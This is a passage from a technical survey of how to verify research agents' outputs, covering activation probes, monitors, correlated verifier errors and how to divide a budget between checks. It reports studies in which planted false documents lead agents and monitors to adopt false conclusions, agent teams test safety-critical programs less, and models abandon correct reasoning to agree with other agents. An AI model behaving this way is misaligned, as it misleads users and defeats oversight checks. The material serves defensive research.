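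One test of Agent-as-a-Verifier used 89 command-line tasks with five recorded runs each. On 36 of the tasks, some runs had succeeded and others had failed, so the result depended on which run the verifier picked. Agent-as-a-Verifier picked a successful run on 30 of them, and a score-based verifier using the same model did so on 24. The scoring rule may favor Agent-as-a-Verifier, because a task counted as a success if any of the runs tied for first place had passed, and a system with only a few possible verdicts will produce more ties than one with fine-grained scores.

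In a second test, an agent received the results of the checks while it was still working.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with Agent-as-a-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

These gains are large, but each task ran only once per condition, and the checked agent took about ten times as long. On the first two benchmarks, the system sent it back to work up to three times if it tried to stop without passing. No comparison gave the unchecked agent the same extra time, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from the checks.

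The system made six wrong choices in the first test. In two cases, it verified a failed run because its checks relied on files the agent had left behind. In two others, it read one phrase of the task too literally and refuted the only successful run. In the last two, it couldn't carry out the decisive check. A research agent's verifier could make the first kind of mistake by treating the agent's notes as if they were the sources.

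### Detectors that read activations

As a language model writes, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token. A detector can use these numbers to estimate whether the model is making something up. The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = σ(**w** · **h**<sub>*i*</sub> + *b*)

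Here **h**<sub>*i*</sub> is the list of activations at token *i*, **w** and *b* are learned, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computing time, since the model produces the activations anyway.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. They had models write long, detailed answers and used Claude with web search to label each name or date as supported or not. On Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also slightly adjusted the model reached 0.90. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen invented item scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71.

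A probe with an AUC of 0.90 can still flag more real items than invented ones. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the real items, the best probe caught 72% of the invented ones. In a report with 100 names and dates, 10 of them invented, it would flag about 7 invented items and 9 real ones. The labels also contain errors. In a test with planted mistakes, the labelling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

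For research agents, the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Obeso and colleagues point out that many errors connect real things in the wrong way, without inventing any single name or number. They also didn't train the probes to detect conflicts with a supplied document. The misread enrolment figure combines both problems, because 213 is a real number from the article, attached to the wrong group.

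#### What the activations reveal

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether it is true. A model with no information about a person may invent a birthplace, and its activations then differ from those during recall. But a model may also generate the false claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with that city, and the same association produces the correct statement that he studied there. With Llama 3 8B, detectors reached an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 on inventions but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors from such associations, which at worst is no better than guessing.

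Errors of association were also more common for well-known subjects. A probe is therefore more useful for catching a made-up reference about an obscure drug than for catching a mix-up between trials of a familiar one.

A probe's advantage over simpler signals also depends on the task. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven older models on trivia questions. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability that the model assigned to its own words predicted errors better than a probe did. Short answers probably explain much of the difference. Obeso and colleagues found that such measures did far better on trivia than on long texts. However, a probe can give a warning before the model has written a word. Roy and colleagues also tried to correct errors by pushing the activations in the direction the probe had learned, but this never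 produced a correct answer.

#### From warning to correction

Asking the model to reconsider works better. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 12B, using labels and questions in the style of Obeso and colleagues. When a probe flagged a statement, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. They trained the model on this task and used other probes to choose the best of 32 attempts. Together, these steps reduced hallucinations by 58%.

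The probes caught only 56% of the hallucinations while the model was writing, although 85% of their flags were right. The model then handled 42% of the caught errors badly. The total reduction was still large, at 58 points, mostly because the corrections stayed in the text and the model wrote more carefully after them. That more careful writing accounted for 35 points, direct repairs for 13, and a general improvement from training for 10. The model that provided the training labels also graded the results, so the labels and grades may share some mistakes.

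Probes can also check tool calls. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, tested probes on 18 open models and found AUCs above 0.80 for most of the models that used tools reliably. The errors included arguments of the right type with the wrong value, which are hard to catch with ordinary program code. Probes worked better in larger models and often recognised kinds of error they had not been trained on. However, the test calls were short and clean, whereas an agent's calls come at the end of a long run. The detector in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) caught more bad calls than methods that compare several samples, but it also raised more false alarms.

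A developer who rents a closed model can't read its activations, but can pass the text through an open model and read that model's activations instead. Obeso and colleagues found that this usually lowered AUC by only 0.02 to 0.04, although detectors did worse on text from larger models. If the open model also receives the source, the developer can use the same approach to check whether the source supports the text. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), a probe on Gemma 2 9B found unsupported passages in news summaries with an F1 score of 0.98, but its best score on a set of artificial contradictions was 0.70, so performance on clean summaries is evidently a poor guide to performance on harder material. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that ReDeEP, another method that reads a stand-in model, reached an AUC of 0.733 on a standard set of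 RAG answers.

### What the monitor may read

A developer who uses a separate model still has to decide how much of the agent's run to show it. Suppose the agent has read the false news story and written that the painkiller trial enrolled 420 people.

| The monitor receives | What it can do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | Search for the trial independently | It may look up a different trial of the same drug |
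| The claim, the question and the cited page | Test whether the page supports the claim | It accepts 420, because the page says so |
| The whole run | Follow the reasoning and see how the agent chose the trial | It may accept 420 because the page, the notes and the draft all agree |

A monitor that sees the agent's whole run also sees any misleading evidence the agent read. In *DRNOISE*, a single false document was enough to mislead strong models that could otherwise find the answer, and a monitor that reads the same document may be misled too. A monitor with too little context may instead reject a correct claim because it lacks a detail, such as when the trial measured pain.

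Few experiments have directly varied how much a monitor reads. When Song withheld the original request from the reviewers, F1 rose by 2 to 3 points for the two Gemini models and hardly changed for GPT-5.4, but Song didn't test these differences for significance. In the experiments with repeated review, reviewers that received the earlier discussion sometimes criticised it instead of the text, yet the repeated reviews with more information did better than those with less. These results don't settle how much a monitor should read.

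The developer can give the monitor information in stages. Agent-as-a-Verifier and MirageCheck both do this, hiding the agent's answer at the stage where it could bias the check. A monitor for the trial report could first receive only the doctor's question and list what a good answer must establish. It could then look up the enrolment and the primary outcome without seeing the agent's figures. It would open the agent's notes and sources only after recording its findings. If it had found an enrolment of 240 in the registry, it would notice the 420 in the notes and could trace it to the news story.

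This order requires a second search, which may return only the same news story. It also can't replace reviewing the whole run, because only the early steps show whether the agent chose one of several trials without saying so.

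## How checks at different points fail together

A developer who doesn't trust any single check can use several. Suppose a check on the agent's notes misses 30% of wrong claims, and so does a check on the finished answer. If the misses are independent, only 9% of wrong claims get past both (0.3 × 0.3). But the two checks may miss the same errors, for example because both rely on the same false page. One check can also weaken another by removing evidence the other needs or by giving an agent a reason to check less.

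### One false document and two defences

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how research agents respond to false documents and whether two defences work better than one. Their framework, MisKnow-Agent, has a language model invent a false conclusion for each of 100 research questions. The model then writes documents supporting it, in the style of a paper, a news article, a blog or a social media post. Each document names a made-up source of high, medium or low standing.

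One question was how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The false conclusion was that a 2024 release of the chemistry program Gaussian had a keyword that solved the problem and that 92% of research groups in the field already used it.

Zhu and colleagues had five models with web search judge every document, and kept only those that all five identified as false. They also confirmed by hand that each of the 100 conclusions was wrong. They then fed the remaining 5,933 documents into the search results of two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three different models. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed it, not if it mentioned the conclusion and rejected it.

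No report adopted the false conclusion without the false documents, but 54.7% did with one document. Further documents added little, with 61.0% for three and 58.3% for five, and their position in the search results hardly mattered. Style mattered more, with 61.0% of reports adopting the conclusion when the three documents were written as papers and 37.5% when they were written as social media posts. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as uploaded sources, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three.

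Zhu and colleagues also varied when the documents arrived, using up to three per run.

| When the false documents arrived | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| In later searches | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| Just before writing | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

WebThinker resisted early documents fairly well but did slightly worse than DeerFlow when they arrived last. Its resistance therefore seems to come from further research, which can turn up contrary evidence or push a false document out of the notes, rather than from judging the document well when it writes. The comparison between the last two rows may exaggerate the effect of timing, because documents in the middle condition appeared only if they matched one of the agent's searches, whereas Zhu and colleagues appended the late ones to the final results. Even so, developers shouldn't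 relax the document check towards the end of a run, when the agent has little time left to discover a mistake.

Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow, one at the start of the run and one at the end. The first was a prompt, added to the user's question, that asked the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified, support every important claim with a primary source or independent reliable ones, and qualify or omit any claim without such support. The second was a refinement agent that picked out the important claims in the finished report and searched for evidence on each. It kept the supported claims, corrected the contradicted ones, and qualified or removed the others.

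| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion, range across three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Verification prompt | 37–57% |
| Refinement agent | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The combination worked best for two of the models. For the third, Intern-S1-Pro, 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion with no defence, 57% with the prompt, 58% with the refinement agent and 62% with both. Chance could explain why the combination did slightly worse than either defence alone, since the difference is only four or five reports in 100. But if the refinement agent had reduced adoption by about a quarter in the reports written with the prompt, as it did on its own, the combined rate would have been about 44% rather than 62%.

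This probably happened because the refinement agent ran on the same model as the research agent and searched the same contaminated collection. It could find the false document again and take it as support. It might even have added the false conclusion to a report that had avoided it. Sharing a model probably made this worse, because models accept their own errors more readily than those of other models, as Jin and colleagues found with medical images.

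The experiment doesn't show how a document filter would have performed, because the early defence was only a prompt. These documents would also be an easy test for a filter, since Zhu and colleagues had kept only those that verifiers could recognise as false. The three models that ran the agents were among the five verifiers, so each had rejected these documents when asked about them directly, yet adopted their conclusions while doing research. A separate document check may be worthwhile even if it uses the same model as the agent, as long as it can search for evidence elsewhere.

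### How often two checks miss the same error

The 9% in the opening example needs a correction when misses are correlated. For a wrong claim, let *X*<sub>1</sub> be 1 if the note check misses it and 0 otherwise, and define *X*<sub>2</sub> the same way for the answer check. The averages of *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are the miss rates *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>. The product *X*<sub>1</sub>*X*<sub>2</sub> is 1 only if both checks miss the claim, so its average is the probability that both miss.

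The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability *a* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*a*(1 − *a*)). This gives

*P*(both miss) = *a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*a*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *a*<sub>1</sub>) · *a*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *a*<sub>2</sub>))

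With both miss rates at 0.3 and ρ at 0.3, the probability that both checks miss a wrong claim is 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.153. Out of 100 wrong claims, 30 get past the note check, and about 15 of those also get past the answer check. The answer check misses 30% of wrong claims overall, but 51% of those the note check let through.

If ρ is 1, the answer check catches nothing that the note check missed. A negative ρ means each check tends to catch what the other misses. At −0.3, only 2.7% of wrong claims would get past both.

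A developer can measure this correlation directly by running both checks on the same wrong claims and counting how many both miss. If each check misses 60 of 200 wrong claims and they miss 31 in common, the joint miss rate is 15.5% and ρ is about 0.31.

Different models can make strongly correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by entailment, the same kind of judgment that a support check makes. Kohli compared the verdicts with the majority view of 100 people and found an average correlation of 0.39 between two models' errors. The number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth is

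*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a ρ of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas fewer than one such failure would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9% of the time. A majority vote was correct on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%.

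Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed about, but this explains little of the correlation. When he shuffled each model's errors among pairs with similar levels of disagreement, the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. The errors included false rejections as well as misses, so 0.39 is a rough guide to ρ for misses. If ρ were 0.39, two checks that each miss 30% would both miss about 17%.

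Persuasive writing may be one reason models share errors. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, a 2026 research agenda, reports that model judges fail most often on derivations and on elaborately written wrong answers. Such an error could get past several otherwise unrelated judges.

Correlation also matters when an agent retries until its answer passes. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors on eight answers to the same prompt, so the eight verdicts were worth only about 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero when the verifier only had to tidy up formatting, such as a unit, but reached 0.69 for some answers with a more complex structure. If a verifier can't handle a certain kind of answer, it will probably misjudge a new attempt at the same question too.

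### Why adding more checks helps less and less

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) extends this reasoning to any number of checks. The system returns an answer only if all *k* checks accept it. Some wrong answers are easier to catch than others, so each has its own probability α of passing a single check.

Suppose half of an agent's errors are easy and half are hard, and every check has a miss rate α of 0.1 on easy errors and 0.5 on hard ones. Out of 100 errors, the first check misses 30, of which 5 are easy and 25 are hard. The second check therefore faces mostly hard errors and misses 43% of those 30. The third check misses 48% of the errors that reach it, because the share of hard errors has risen again.

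The probability that an error gets past all *k* checks is the average of α<sup>*k*</sup> over all the agent's errors, which Han calls *m<sub>k</sub>*. If a share *p* of the answers was correct at the start and the checks never reject a correct answer, the share of correct answers among those returned is

*r<sub>k</sub>* = *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*m<sub>k</sub>*)

To calculate *m<sub>k</sub>*, Han assumes that α follows a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters. Calling these *u* and *v*,

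*m<sub>k</sub>* = *u*/(*u* + *v*) × (*u* + 1)/(*u* + *v* + 1) × … × (*u* + *k* − 1)/(*u* + *v* + *k* − 1)

Each factor is the next check's miss rate on the errors that reach it. The correlation between two checks is 1/(*u* + *v* + 1). A small *v* means many errors get past almost every check.

The table uses Han's main example, in which half of the answers are correct at the start, the average miss rate is 30% and the correlation is 0.3. These values give a *u* of 0.7 and a *v* of about 1.63.

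| Checks | Errors reaching the last check that it misses | Returned answers that are correct | The same if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 74% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 86% | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

A developer who assumed the checks were independent would expect about 0.24% of the returned answers to be wrong after five checks. The actual figure would be 4.7%, about 20 times as high. After ten checks, the actual figure would be about 3,000 times the expected one. Independent checks each cut the remaining errors by the same factor, but with correlated checks *m<sub>k</sub>* eventually shrinks only in proportion to *k*<sup>−*v*</sup>, so doubling the number of checks in this example leaves roughly a third of the errors.

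#### Errors that no check catches

The table assumes that every error has some chance of being caught. If a share *w* of the errors gets past every check, *m<sub>k</sub>* can never fall below *w*, and the share of correct answers can never exceed

*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

If half of the answers are correct at the start and 10% of the errors can't be caught by any check, at most 91% of the answers that pass will be correct. Checks that only compare claims with retrieved pages, for example, can't catch the news story's false enrolment figure of 420, however often they run.

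The ceiling is hard to measure. Han simulated one set of errors in which 10% always got past a check and another in which 10% got past it 97% of the time. The ceiling was 91% for the first set and 100% for the second, but the two looked nearly identical with five verdicts per error. It was possible to tell them apart with 50.

#### When more checks do harm

Real checks also reject correct answers, and some correct answers are more likely to be rejected than others. Another check improves the result only if it accepts the remaining correct answers more often than the remaining wrong ones. This may eventually stop being true, because the wrong answers that remain are those the verifier accepts almost every time, while even the best correct answers may sometimes be rejected.

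Han gives an example with checks that accept 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of correct answers among those returned rises from 69.0% with one check to 78.7% with five, then falls to 75.1% with ten and 62.3% with twenty. If the correct answers' acceptance rates follow a beta distribution with parameters *u*′ and *v*′, the turning point is

*k*† = (*uv*′ − *u*′*v*)/(*v* − *v*′)

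With *u*′ at 8 and *v*′ at 4, *k*† is about 4.3, so the fifth check still helps but the sixth does harm. Even five checks may be too many, because by the same formulas they would reject about 82% of the correct answers, a large loss for an increase from 69% to 79%.

#### How far the theory applies

Han tested the theory only on synthetic data. Fitted to eight simulated verdicts per error, it predicted that 95.4% of answers would be correct after five checks, and the true figure was 95.3%. This shows that the method can recover a known pattern, but not that real agents' errors follow that pattern.

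The theory also assumes interchangeable checks on one answer, such as ten calls to the same verifier. Checks at different stages aren't interchangeable, because an error that is easy to catch at one stage may be impossible to catch at another. A step check that is given only the news story will accept 420, but a document check that looks up the registry could flag the story.

Some errors also arise after the early checks have finished. If the model that writes the report attaches the wrong citation, the answer check is the first that could catch the mistake, so no earlier check has removed the easy cases. Earlier checks leave the answer check with harder cases only among errors that were already present when they ran, such as the misread enrolment figure of 213. A developer who wants to know what an answer check adds should measure its miss rate on claims that have been through the rest of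 the pipeline.

### Checks that share evidence

A false page can mislead the agent and every later check that relies on that page. Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *FinVeriQA* with 60 questions about company filings. They gave a small model, Mistral-7B, the passage that contained the answer, but with one figure changed, for example raised by 18% or cut by 27%.

The model's most common answer out of five attempts was correct half the time with the original passages and never with the altered ones. But agreement among the attempts rose slightly, from 0.55 to 0.59, so a developer who used agreement as a sign of confidence would have had no warning.

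Rajpurohit and colleagues then compared two simple checks on the wrong answers. Searching the altered passage for the answer's figure caught 35% of them, while searching the original passage caught 77%. With a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, the rates were 68% and 90% on 40 questions.

The check against the altered passage could catch only figures that didn't appear there, so it accepted every answer that repeated the planted error. The check against the original could still miss an answer that gave some other figure from the same passage. Its 77% is an upper bound for a real system, because the researchers knew which passage was correct, whereas a real verifier would have to find it.

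Several agents can also repeat an error they all inherited. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, points out that a large majority may then reflect a single mistake. Before treating agreement as confirmation, a program could group the agents' answers by original source and count each source once. Five notes based on the same press release would then count as one piece of evidence.

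A verifier that has the original material may not use it. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed of true fragments that suggested a false connection. They accepted the resulting rumour more than half the time, even when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. The paper suggests recording which fragments support a conclusion and which connections an agent added, so that a later verifier can test the added connections directly.

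In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found similar neglect in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error from the system's working state. Claude read and annotated each run only once, so these rates depend on its judgment. If they are roughly right, many systems would benefit more from a verifier that can read and correct what they have already found than from another search.

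Varying the form of a check can also help. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested this with pairs of formal specifications, which are precise descriptions of what a program should do. When both specifications in a pair were wrong, they shared the same error in 25.2% of cases on one benchmark and 10.1% on another if they were written in the same formal language. These rates fell to 21.9% and 5.7% if they were written in different languages. For a research agent, the equivalent might be to have one check reread the article and another recalculate the enrolment from the group sizes.

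### Filters that remove evidence a later check needs

A document filter can also harm a later check by discarding a true page. In *Verification Without Sufficiency*, Kumar (2026) studied this with questions that need facts from several paragraphs. One question was which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One paragraph names the actress, Shirley Temple, and another gives her position. Neither paragraph answers the question alone, so a filter that tests whether each one entails the answer may reject both.

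Kumar compared such a filter with no filter on three sets of questions, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write the answers.

| Question set | Needed paragraphs kept: no filter | Filter | Correct answers: no filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 92% | 46% | 47.0% | 33.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 87% | 42% | 34.0% | 27.8% |
| MuSiQue (two-step questions) | 74% | 35% | 20.9% | 9.7% |

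Lowering the filter's threshold didn't solve the problem. Even at the most lenient setting Kumar tried, the filter rejected about 84% of the HotpotQA paragraphs that contained the answer. On all three sets, the filter also hurt a 3-billion-parameter model more than a 0.5-billion-parameter one, probably because the larger model could have made better use of the rejected paragraphs. Kumar didn't test larger models.

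The painkiller question has the same structure, because showing that the trial missed its goal requires both the registry entry and the article. If a filter discards the registry entry, an answer check that receives only the remaining pages lacks the same evidence as the agent. The check may then reject the correct conclusion as unsupported. It could also accept the claim that sleep was the primary outcome if the article is vague about what that outcome was.

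Kumar's remedy is to compare each paragraph with the sub-question it is supposed to answer. On MuSiQue, this raised the filter's AUC for finding the paragraph needed at a later step from 0.55, close to guessing, to 0.84. But that result used sub-questions supplied with the dataset, and the AUC was only 0.64 when an ordinary language model wrote them. Kumar didn't test whether the repaired filter leads to better answers.

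If a developer keeps rejected pages with a warning attached, the warning should include the filter's reason. A page rejected as irrelevant may be worth rereading once the answer check finds a gap, while a page rejected as false needs confirmation from another source.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

Working in a team can also weaken an agent's checks. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to act less because someone else might. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested for it in Claude models by giving the same job to either one agent or a team of a manager and eight programmers.

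In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two.

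In another job, the agents wrote a program that recommends news articles. They had to choose between more views and less misinformation. The gap was smaller on this job, at 3 to 17 points, and was smallest for Mythos Preview.

The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, averaged across the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
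|---|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Team with a written safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with one agent in charge of safety | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with both the document and the safety lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents review one another's work. They tried separate reviewers, mutual review and review by the manager, with and without instructions to look for safety problems. None of these reliably closed the gap. The safety lead had a broader task than a reviewer of one module, since it had to test the complete program and could change any part of it.

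Less checking seems to explain part of the difference between teams and single agents. On the sepsis task with Mythos Preview, teams tested the complete program less often, noticed harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix the ones they noticed. Across all five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference. On the news task, they accounted for 16%, which was not statistically significant. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours, so the 84% doesn't prove that less checking caused the difference.

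These agents were writing software, not checking factual claims, but a similar effect in a research agent would let more errors through. Suppose a note check misses 30% of errors when it works alone but 50% when another agent will review the answer. If the answer check misses 30%, then 15% of errors get past both, even if the misses are independent. A developer who had measured each check separately would expect 9%. A correlation of 0.3 between two checks that each miss 30% would cause about the same increase.

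Checks can also fail together when one checker sees another's verdict. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) told models that simulated auditors had agreed on a wrong answer. With two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy on a set of general research tasks fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not give in on any of the three task sets. Auditors from the model's own family did more harm than a mixed group. In one setting, the model's reasoning was valid in 68% of runs but only 23% of its final answers were correct, so it often reached the right answer and then gave a different one. The experiment can't fully separate conformity from reduced effort.

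As with a monitor, a developer can avoid part of this problem by hiding earlier verdicts until each verifier has recorded its own. One agent should also be responsible for the complete answer, with access to the original pages and permission to correct any sentence.

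## What each check costs and how to divide a fixed budget

Few developers can afford to run every check at every point. The best choice of checks depends on what each one costs and how many errors it catches that the others would miss.

### The parts of the cost

A verifier has to judge a number of items at a certain price each. Every rejection then makes the agent search again or rewrite something, whether or not the rejection was right. If a check judges *n* items at a price *p* and rejects *r* of them, and each rejection causes extra work costing *w*, the total is

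*C* = *np* + *rw*

The table applies this to a 30-claim report on the painkiller trial. The figures are invented, and a unit could be a cent or a thousand tokens.

| Check | Items | Price per item | Rejections | Extra work per rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | 20 pages | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| Step check | 40 notes and inferences | 1 | 4 | 5 | 60 |
| Answer check | 30 claims | 2 | 6 | 5 | 90 |

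Checks also add delay and remove some correct material. The total includes neither effect, so the developer has to set a limit on each or assign it a price.

Verifying an agent's output can cost far more than producing it. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured common ways of verifying a single output and found that they increased cost by up to 53.2 times and delay by up to 28.9 times. This is probably partly because the agent ran on a model with 8 billion parameters, while one of the verifiers used a model with 70 billion. More expensive checks didn't reliably improve accuracy, and some checks lowered it.

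Like *interwhen*, their system hides some of the delay by running checks in parallel with later steps, and it discards the later work if the verifier changes a result. If the verifier leaves a result unchanged with probability *m*, the expected waste is (1 − *m*) times the work in the later steps and their checks. With *m* at 0.7 and 30 units of later work, the agent wastes 9 units on average. On three benchmarks, checking in parallel reduced the average time to a fully verified result by 22% to 49%.

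### Which check can catch which error

The next table compares the checks on the four errors from the painkiller example. "Yes" means the verifier has the evidence it needs to catch the error, though it may still miss it.

| Error | Document check | Step check | Action check on an email | Answer check against retrieved pages | Answer check with a new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False page (420 enrolled) | If it has a good reference | If another page disagrees | If another page disagrees | If another page disagrees | If it finds the registry |
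| Misreading (213 enrolled) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unsound conclusion (the trial met its goal) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong citation | No | If the note has the citation | If the email has the citation | Yes | No |

A new search won't catch a wrong citation because it doesn't check the cited link. An error in the source page itself is the hardest to catch, since every check needs another source that contradicts the page.

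### A worked budget

Suppose that 6 of the report's 30 claims are false, 2 because of false pages and 4 because of the agent's own errors. The document check removes half of the false claims that come from pages. The step check removes a quarter of those and half of the agent's own errors, and the answer check removes a quarter of the false claims from pages and three quarters of the agent's own errors. These rates are also invented. The table assumes that the checks miss errors independently, and the fractions are averages over many such reports.

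| Checks | Cost | False claims left from pages | Left from the agent | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Document | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Step | 60 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Answer | 90 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Document and step | 100 | 0.75 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Document and answer | 130 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Step and answer | 150 | 1.13 | 0.5 | 1.63 |
| All three | 190 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 1.06 |

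The step check uses the fewest units per error removed, at 24, compared with 26 for the answer check and 40 for the document check. But a developer with 100 units who chooses the step check first has only enough left for the document check. Those two checks together leave 2.75 false claims, while the answer check alone leaves 2.5 and uses fewer units. Comparing whole combinations is safer than starting with the check that uses the fewest units per error.

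Each pair leaves more false claims if its two checks tend to miss the same errors. If the document check already removes every source error the answer check would catch, the two together leave 2 false claims instead of 1.75. Step and answer checks could overlap much more. If the answer check would catch everything the step check catches, the pair leaves 2.5, the same as the answer check alone, and the extra 60 units remove nothing. Document and answer checks are the safer pair for a developer who hasn't measured the overlap, and they use less of the budget.

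Adding the document check to the answer check removes another 0.75 false claims, or 0.5 after allowing for the overlap between the two checks. That is 53 or 80 units per false claim removed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false claim would do to the doctor's patients.

The ranking also depends on how many of the six false claims come from false pages.

| False claims from pages | Left by document check | Left by step check | Left by answer check |
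|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 of 6 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 of 6 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 5 of 6 | 3.5 | 4.25 | 4 |
| 6 of 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The answer check leaves the fewest errors as long as false pages cause less than three quarters of the errors. The document check removes the most errors per unit spent once that share reaches one half. Few developers know this share for their own agent, and the studies that traced errors through research agents didn't measure it. A developer could estimate it by comparing a sample of the agent's claims with original records, such as registry entries.

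The example treats every agent error as equally harmful. Ro and colleagues tested how harm depends on position by inserting faults at different steps of more than 100 automatically generated workflows. Faults in the last step damaged the result most, followed by faults in the first step. Later steps often repaired faults in the middle. Steps that combined many inputs were also more vulnerable. With the same number of verifiers, giving priority to the last step, then the first, then the steps with the most inputs gave better results than spacing the checks evenly or at random. The tasks were mostly coding, mathematics and instruction following. The experiment measured how much harm an error does at each step, not how often the agent makes one there.

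### Paying for several attempts

Another way to spend the budget is to run the whole task several times and check where the results differ. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *VERIHARNESS* on five benchmarks of professional work, such as legal memos, spreadsheets and code. The agent made ten attempts at each task. One copy of the same model checked disputed claims against the source files, and another looked for errors in the claims that all the attempts shared. A third copy chose the best attempt and, in the full version, corrected it.

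The table compares this with LLM-as-a-Verifier, which ranks the attempts by comparing them in pairs on several criteria. Scores are averages over the five benchmarks, and costs are per task.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash: score | Cost of checking | Claude Opus 4.8: score | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | none | 49.6 | none |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 49.5 | about $14 | 51.2 | about $8 |
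| VeriHarness, choosing only | 51.6 | $1.44 | 53.7 | $3.92 |
| VeriHarness with corrections | 53.4 | about $4 | 56.1 | about $12 |

Majority voting added less than one point with either model. A plain agent with VeriHarness's tools, but not its instructions or procedure, achieved about half of the gain from choosing.

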